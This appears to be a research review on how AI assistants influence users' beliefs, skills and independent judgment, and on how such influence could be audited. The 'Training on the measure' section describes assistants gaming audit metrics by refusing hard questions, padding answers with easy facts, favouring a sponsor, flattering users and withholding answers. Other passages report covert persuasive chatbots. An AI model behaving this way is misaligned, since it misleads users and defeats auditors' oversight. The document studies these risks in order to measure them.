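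Two longer studies found larger losses but didn't assign AI use at random. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear, so a test after one week could miss most of the harm. The researchers compared students who began using AI at different times. If some turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school, part of the drop in scores attributed to AI would come from that loss of interest.

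The other study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), concerns doctors looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Trattner reports that doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Something else may have changed over the same period, such as the mix of patients.

Other studies found no loss. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 1,174 Argentine adults an AI assistant for a business problem. When all participants then answered questions without it, those who had used AI did no worse than the control group, and less educated users did 0.17 standard deviations better. But the questions were about the same business problem, so people may have been remembering what the AI had told them. Trattner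 also describes a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024), in which AI helped people while they used it but led to no lasting learning and no detectable loss.

How people use AI seems to matter a great deal. In the second trial by Liu and colleagues, people who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Strömberg and colleagues found the losses concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who seemed to be outsourcing their homework, judging by high scores and very short completion times. People in both comparisons chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation could explain the gaps. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. In that study, people who asked for help with logic puzzles later got 3.42 items right per minute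 when working alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked.

Randomised evidence on how to prevent the loss is mixed. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) that Trattner reviews, unrestricted AI lowered high-school students' later maths scores, but a tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this. Trattner also reports a study that randomly assigned 552 Americans to three ways of practising claim checking. One group saw the AI's verdict first, while another had to look at evidence and make a judgment before seeing it. About eight days later, those who had judged first were no better at assessing new claims alone, and may have been worse (p = 0.052). Making people think before they see an answer may therefore not be enough.

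### Should a better source's verdict replace your own reasons?

If D is much better than its users at judging drugs, perhaps they *should* stop weighing the evidence themselves. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a similar view about human experts. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the AI version *AI preemptionism*, the view that the verdict of a recognised and more reliable AI should replace a person's own reasons rather than just add to them.

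The main argument for deferring to an AI is its track record. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of every 100 yes-or-no questions and a user on 60, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 42 questions, and the AI is right on 36 of those. A user who keeps her own answer on a random half of the disagreements gets 75 right overall, while one who always follows the AI gets 90.

But a user who chooses well when to disagree can do even better. If she spots three of the six questions that she gets right and the AI gets wrong, and overrules only one of its correct answers, she scores 92. Her judgment is therefore useful even alongside a better source, as long as she can tell when to overrule it.

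Lange raises three objections to preemptionism and thinks AI makes each of them worse:

- An authority may have missed something you know, and an AI's record of success can make people assume it has already considered everything.
- People can become trapped in a community that trusts a bad authority, and AI shows fewer signs of error, such as hesitation.
- If you discard your own reasons for a verdict that comes without any, you have no basis left for the belief except trust.

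Lange proposes treating the AI's verdict as one strong reason among others. In practice, people would still defer by default, but they would reconsider if the question lay outside the field where the AI had proved reliable, if the AI showed bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable source disagreed, or if they had evidence that the verdict probably didn't take into account.

This seems right, but applying it takes some skill. A patient can notice that a doctor disagrees with D but may not know whether D handles a particular kind of drug badly, and D's verdicts, given without reasons, offer no clues. Lange argues that staying alert to such exceptions would help stop experts losing their skills. It would, but experts may not stay alert. In the film experiments, even financial incentives only partly restored people's caution.

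In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) use the word *epistemia* for a condition in which fluent, plausible text takes the place of evaluating evidence. Search engines used to return several documents for people to compare, whereas a chatbot gives them one finished answer. They argue that this bypasses evaluation even when the answer is correct, so making models more accurate wouldn't solve the problem.

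Encyclopedias also give finished answers, and few people think consulting one damages judgment. The paper replies that a language model has no internal means of forming or testing beliefs, so it isn't the kind of source that could deserve trust. This goes too far, because a source's reliability can justify trust even if nobody knows how it works inside, and some models' internal confidence is better calibrated than their users' confidence in them. Whether correct answers displace users' own evaluation is an empirical question, and the film experiments, which share two authors with the paper, tested only wrong answers.

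Dependence on others is normal. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher John Hardwig, who pointed out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone relies on scientists, journalists and other experts. Philosophers often call this epistemic dependence too, without implying that it weakens anyone. Most people who know that the Earth orbits the Sun couldn't prove it, and they are better off than if they believed only what they could prove.

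People have handed mental work to tools since the invention of writing. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that earlier tools often reorganised human thinking without causing decline. But they think AI differs because it can take over evaluating evidence as well as memory and arithmetic. They therefore think the danger is delegating without deciding which judgments people should keep, rather than losing skills as such.

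Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowerment in conversations with Claude, also consider losing a skill or deferring to others harmful only if it distorts what someone believes, values or does. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. Children reasonably defer to their parents, and some adults choose to give others authority over them.

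By this standard, D's users have lost nothing important as long as D is available and accurate. That could change if D failed and they needed to judge a drug themselves.

### When everyone relies on the same source

An AI can improve every user's accuracy and still make the group worse at finding the truth. Suppose 21 doctors vote on whether a drug works. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If all 21 instead adopt the answer of an AI that is right 90% of the time, each doctor becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time, because every doctor is wrong whenever the AI is.

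Real doctors read the same journals and make some of the same mistakes, so the loss would be smaller than this. A group that already shared most of its errors could even gain. The comparison also depends on people pooling their views, which patients deciding alone mostly don't do.

Marchal and colleagues warn that if most AI systems learn from overlapping data and have similar objectives, they may share ways of framing problems and weighing evidence. Asking a second chatbot would then be a weaker check on the first than it seems.

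Neither $G$ nor $R$ measures this, because both are averages over individuals. Researchers could record how often one user is wrong when another is. In the example, this rate rises from 30% for independent doctors to 100% for doctors who copy the AI. For a fair comparison, researchers would also measure how often people who use the same newspaper or search engine share their mistakes.

### Insurance, or valuable in itself?

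If D never made a mistake and were always available, whether its users had lost anything would depend on why independent judgment matters.

One view is that people's own judgment matters only as insurance against D's errors. Its value then depends on how often D fails, how serious the failures are and how well people cope with them. An average over all cases can understate that value, because people need their own judgment most when D meets an unfamiliar problem or the firm that makes D changes it for the worse. For the same reason, dependence on D increases the firm's performative power. But not everyone needs to maintain this judgment. A few well-funded testers might protect millions of patients better than each patient's own weakened skills would.

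Others think that working out what to believe is part of running one's own life, even when someone else would do it better. This view is most persuasive for moral and political questions. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgments for theirs may disempower them even when the substitution is well intended. The view is much less persuasive for questions about drug interactions. In the worked case, a user who refused the AI's help in order to preserve her own judgment would give up 20 points of accuracy now to avoid losing five later, which is a large sacrifice if the questions concern her health.

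If independent judgment is valuable only as insurance, the third category is a risk of future inaccuracy rather than a separate kind of harm, and a long enough study could in principle include it in an accuracy score. No accuracy score can measure the loss if independent judgment also matters in itself. Either way, independent judgment is worth testing separately, because D's users will keep scoring well for as long as D works. By the time their mistakes reveal the problem, they may need years to relearn what they have forgotten.

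## From experiments to everyday use, and what happens when the measure becomes a target

Most of the experiments described so far paid people to have a conversation that researchers had designed. An audit of a deployed assistant has to measure its effect on people who use it for their own purposes. Two studies from 2026 suggest this effect can be much smaller than in those experiments.

### One long argument, or eight weeks of hints

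*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities, had participants rate a British policy from 0 to 100, argue about it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rate it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

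| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, and the coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI lost its whole lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at human length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

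The effects also faded among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

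The overt result is consistent with the laboratory results. If attitudes have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the AI's 12.9 points in the contest with human persuaders equal 0.43 standard deviations.

The covert result is harder to interpret, because it combines how often the policy came up with how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. If only one participant in ten raised the subject, an average of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.34 among those who did, nearly as large as the effect of the overt conversation. The comparison also leaves out any influence the unmodified chatbot had, which may not be zero. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with a model that had no instruction to persuade still moved opinions about as far as one of the study's two persuasive versions moved them in the opposite direction.

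### How many people an audit needs

The number of people required in each of two groups is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes multiplies $n$ by $1 - r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between their earlier and later attitudes.

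| Difference to detect | People per group | With adjustment, if $r$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 120 | 44 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 4,900 |

If Kalla's three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.12, or about 0.07 with the adjustment in the table. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large average effect of covert persuasion, but it can't distinguish a small effect from none.

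Separating accurate from inaccurate influence takes many more people. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant changes users' beliefs more when it is right than when it is wrong. The auditor needs four groups, one with the assistant and one without it for each kind of question. Detecting a gap of 0.034 between the two effects takes about 27,200 people in each group, or 109,000 in total. Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed.

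Rare errors are even harder to detect. If the assistant misleads one user in ten and shifts that user's beliefs by 0.034, the average shift across all users is 0.0034, and the auditor needs about 1.4 million people per group. The solution is to choose the questions in advance and randomly assign users to groups when they ask one. Both groups then include only people who asked the question, so the result isn't diluted by those who didn't.

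### Do laboratory results overstate the danger?

Kalla argues that laboratory studies probably overstate how much chatbots persuade people in everyday use, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it. Laboratory studies pay people to receive the message. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports the team's estimate that, once the price of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign but not transformative.

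Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the 2026 American midterm elections and found little. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot's text messages, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 170 to 340 long conversations. If each worked as well as Kalla's overt one, about 36 to 71 people would change their position, before any of the effect faded.

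Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because polling errors have many causes and an AI-generated advertisement isn't a conversation. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts more broadly that most people will keep consuming little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits.

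One reply is that small effects add up across a large population. A change of one percentage point among 100 million users would amount to a million people. But Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, so in a vote many of those changes would cancel out. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a firm pushed everyone in the same direction.

Another reply is that an assistant can renew a fading effect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that 36 to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If monthly conversations each added 10 points, and 40% of the total survived to the next one, the shift would level off at about 17 points, assuming repeated arguments work as well as new ones. The eight-week experiment is a more direct test of repetition, and it gives the idea little support.

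The sceptics' case is weaker for users who haven't made up their minds. Someone who asks an assistant which fund to buy is already paying attention and may have no earlier opinion to defend. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund cut them by almost 30 points. The effect was no weaker when the chatbot was presented as a bank's and its interest was disclosed. The book-shopping experiment also found large effects on people with little at stake. Scepticism therefore seems much better supported for mass political persuasion than for advice that people ask for.

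### Simulated users and belief tracing

Researchers are also looking for cheaper substitutes for large human trials. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after every message instead of only before and after the conversation. Of the 84 people they grouped by how their beliefs changed over time, 44 barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's position on average. The other 40 moved a long way early on, then drifted partly back, ending about 44 points closer. An auditor could use such a record to see whether assistant B's users changed their beliefs when it cited the invented trial or before that. However, Moore and colleagues acknowledge that asking someone the same question repeatedly can itself affect the answers.

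They also built a simulated user around a *Bayesian network*, a map of related beliefs that records how a change in one should alter the others. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate claims. The simulator treats each claim as evidence, updates the relevant beliefs, and uses a language model to write a reply consistent with them. The team compared this simulator with real people and with two simulators that used only a language model prompted to play the user.

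| | How human it looked (0–100) | Replay error | Extra movement under bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.151 | – |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 0.143 | −6.9 points |
| Plain language model | 64.7 | 0.145 | +7.6 points |
| Language model shown the network | 64.2 | 0.145 | +9.8 points |

The last column compares GPT-5's arguments with a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. Both language-model simulators moved further in response to the bare assertion. Among six persuaders, the one making bare assertions ranked second with one of these simulators and first with the other, ahead of most or all of the leading AI models, but last with the Bayesian network. An audit based on a plain language model could therefore rank assistants nearly backwards.

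Another language model gave the Bayesian network its high score in the first column after reading the transcripts, so the score is less impressive than it looks. Replay error is closer to what an auditor needs. It measures how far a simulator's final beliefs and belief changes were from those of a real person who started with similar beliefs. All three simulators had about the same error, slightly lower than when another real person was used as the prediction. This isn't surprising, because individuals vary a lot and a simulator can keep its error down by staying near the average. The test covered only one proposition, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot.

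The network's update doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so an invented trial could move it as far as a real one. This may be realistic, given how poorly people spotted false claims in the contest with human persuaders, but someone still has to check the facts separately. For now, simulators seem useful for finding conversations worth testing with real people, much as the language models in *The Hidden Puppet Master* could partly predict belief change. No simulator has been shown to detect an effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations.

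Developers may also train models on simulators. *TRACER* (2026) describes a simulated customer trained on real users' conversations and proposes using it to train AI agents. In its marketing tests, the models that gave the best responses weren't reliably the most persuasive. Moore and colleagues warn that a simulator that reacts unlike a human can reward the wrong strategies. A model trained against the plain simulators above might learn to repeat itself.

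### Training on the measure

According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Each measure of influence has a cheap route to a better score:

| Target | Cheap way to improve the score | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Less raw influence | Say less and hedge everything | Test what users learned |
| More accurate user beliefs | Decline hard questions | Count a refusal as no improvement |
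| More accurate claims | Add easy, true facts | Check the claims on which the conclusion depends |
| Same answer with and without a sponsor | Favour the sponsor's product in both cases | Compare with a fair answer |
| Higher endorsement | Agree with users | Explain the influence before asking |
| Better unaided judgment | Withhold answers | Report accuracy with the assistant too |

The first of these might also leave people feeling they learned less. In the contest with human persuaders, when the researchers limited the AI's speed and length, its influence fell by 4.2 points, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale.

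An assistant can raise its score by declining hard questions if the auditor counts only the questions it answers. Suppose it improves users' Brier scores by 0.20 on each of 70 easy questions and by 0.05 on each of 30 hard ones. Its average improvement is 0.155 if it answers everything and 0.20 if it declines the hard ones. If the auditor instead counts each refusal as zero improvement, declining the hard questions lowers the average to 0.14. But some refusals are right, such as when the evidence is too poor to support any answer, and training on this corrected score would slightly discourage them.

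Padding with true statements is just as easy. Ten more would raise B's average claim rating from 85.5 to about 90 without removing the invented trial.

A company could pass the sponsor test by training the assistant to prefer that sponsor's products all the time. The test would then show no difference, even though the assistant was always biased.

Flattery is probably the most likely failure, because companies already train on user ratings, and people often rate misleading conversations highly. Training on whether users still approve after being told how the AI influenced them would be safer, but it would also reward whichever kind of influence sounds most innocent when the company describes it.

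The DeliberationBench paper advises against training on its benchmark for similar reasons. Using several measures together makes cheating harder, since an assistant that says less to reduce its influence will usually lose points on accuracy. An auditor can also keep the questions secret and replace them after each test. A developer can still train on the same general type of question, but then the assistant has to get better at answering that type, which is closer to what the auditor wanted.

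### Do warnings also block accurate information?

One could also try to protect users instead of changing the assistant. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. All participants then discussed a political topic with a model instructed to change their view. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37 to 59%) without significantly lowering general trust in AI.

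In points, the reduction looks smaller than 48%. The pooled estimate is about 2 points on a 100-point scale, while attitudes without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which makes the reduction about a quarter. This ratio is only approximate because the averages weight topics differently, but the 48% shouldn't be taken as precise either. Telling people which way the model would argue made no detectable difference beyond the general warning.

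Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also makes people reject accurate information, and they leave its effect on accurate and beneficial persuasion to future work. They instructed all their models to persuade, mostly against the participant's existing view and on issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. In their first experiment, the model used either facts or emotional appeals, and the warning's effect didn't differ significantly across topics and strategies. This is mildly worrying because it gives no sign that the warning made people more selective about the kind of argument they accepted.

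*Just the Facts* gives some contrary evidence. Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of 97% or more that debunking keeps at least half its usual effect when participants are told the AI will try to persuade them. But they didn't warn participants about bias or selective evidence, so the literacy warning might weaken the effect more.

Whether a warning helps depends on how often people meet misleading assistants. Suppose an honest assistant moves users 12 points toward the truth, a misleading one moves them 12 points away, and nine conversations in ten are honest. Users then gain 9.6 points on average, and a warning that halves every effect reduces that gain to 4.8. A warning would leave users better off only if it prevented more than nine points of harm in each misleading conversation for every point of benefit it blocked in each honest one. A proper test would randomise both the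 warning and the assistant's honesty, on questions with known answers.

### Who could run an audit

Public institutes can already run large experiments. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in total over two years. But a single test for an effect of 0.034 would, without adjustment, need a third of that many participants, and the four-group test of accurate and inaccurate influence would need more than the total.

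Academics can work without a company's permission by recruiting volunteers and altering what they see, as the search-engine experiment did with a browser extension. But if that study's 85 volunteers were split into two groups and each answered one belief question, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Covert experiments on the public would reach more people, but they raise ethical problems. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines the tactics that covert AI agents used in a field experiment that was later discontinued.

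The companies themselves could most easily find small effects, since 109,000 people is only about one in a thousand users of a service with 100 million. But they have little reason to look for or publish effects that would embarrass them. A sensible arrangement would be for the company to carry out the randomisation and for an outside auditor to choose the questions, hold the answer key and receive each participant's results.

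The auditor would need to know which version of the assistant each participant used, its hidden instructions and sponsors, and every answer or refusal it gave. The auditor would also need usage figures to see how often people ask each kind of question. Consenting participants would have to report their beliefs, since the company's logs can't supply that information.

Participants' actions matter too. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a trial with about 4,000 Americans in which a short AI conversation about inflation changed how people's expectations affected their spending, but left their uncertainty and their understanding of economics largely unchanged. A survey of only their uncertainty and understanding would have missed most of the effect. An opinion may also shift without anyone acting on it.

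Conversations about illness, debt and politics are too sensitive to hand over in bulk, even to a trusted auditor. The company could keep them on its own servers and let the auditor run the analysis there, releasing only totals. The auditor would then need to check that the logs were complete, for example by planting test conversations and seeing whether they appear.
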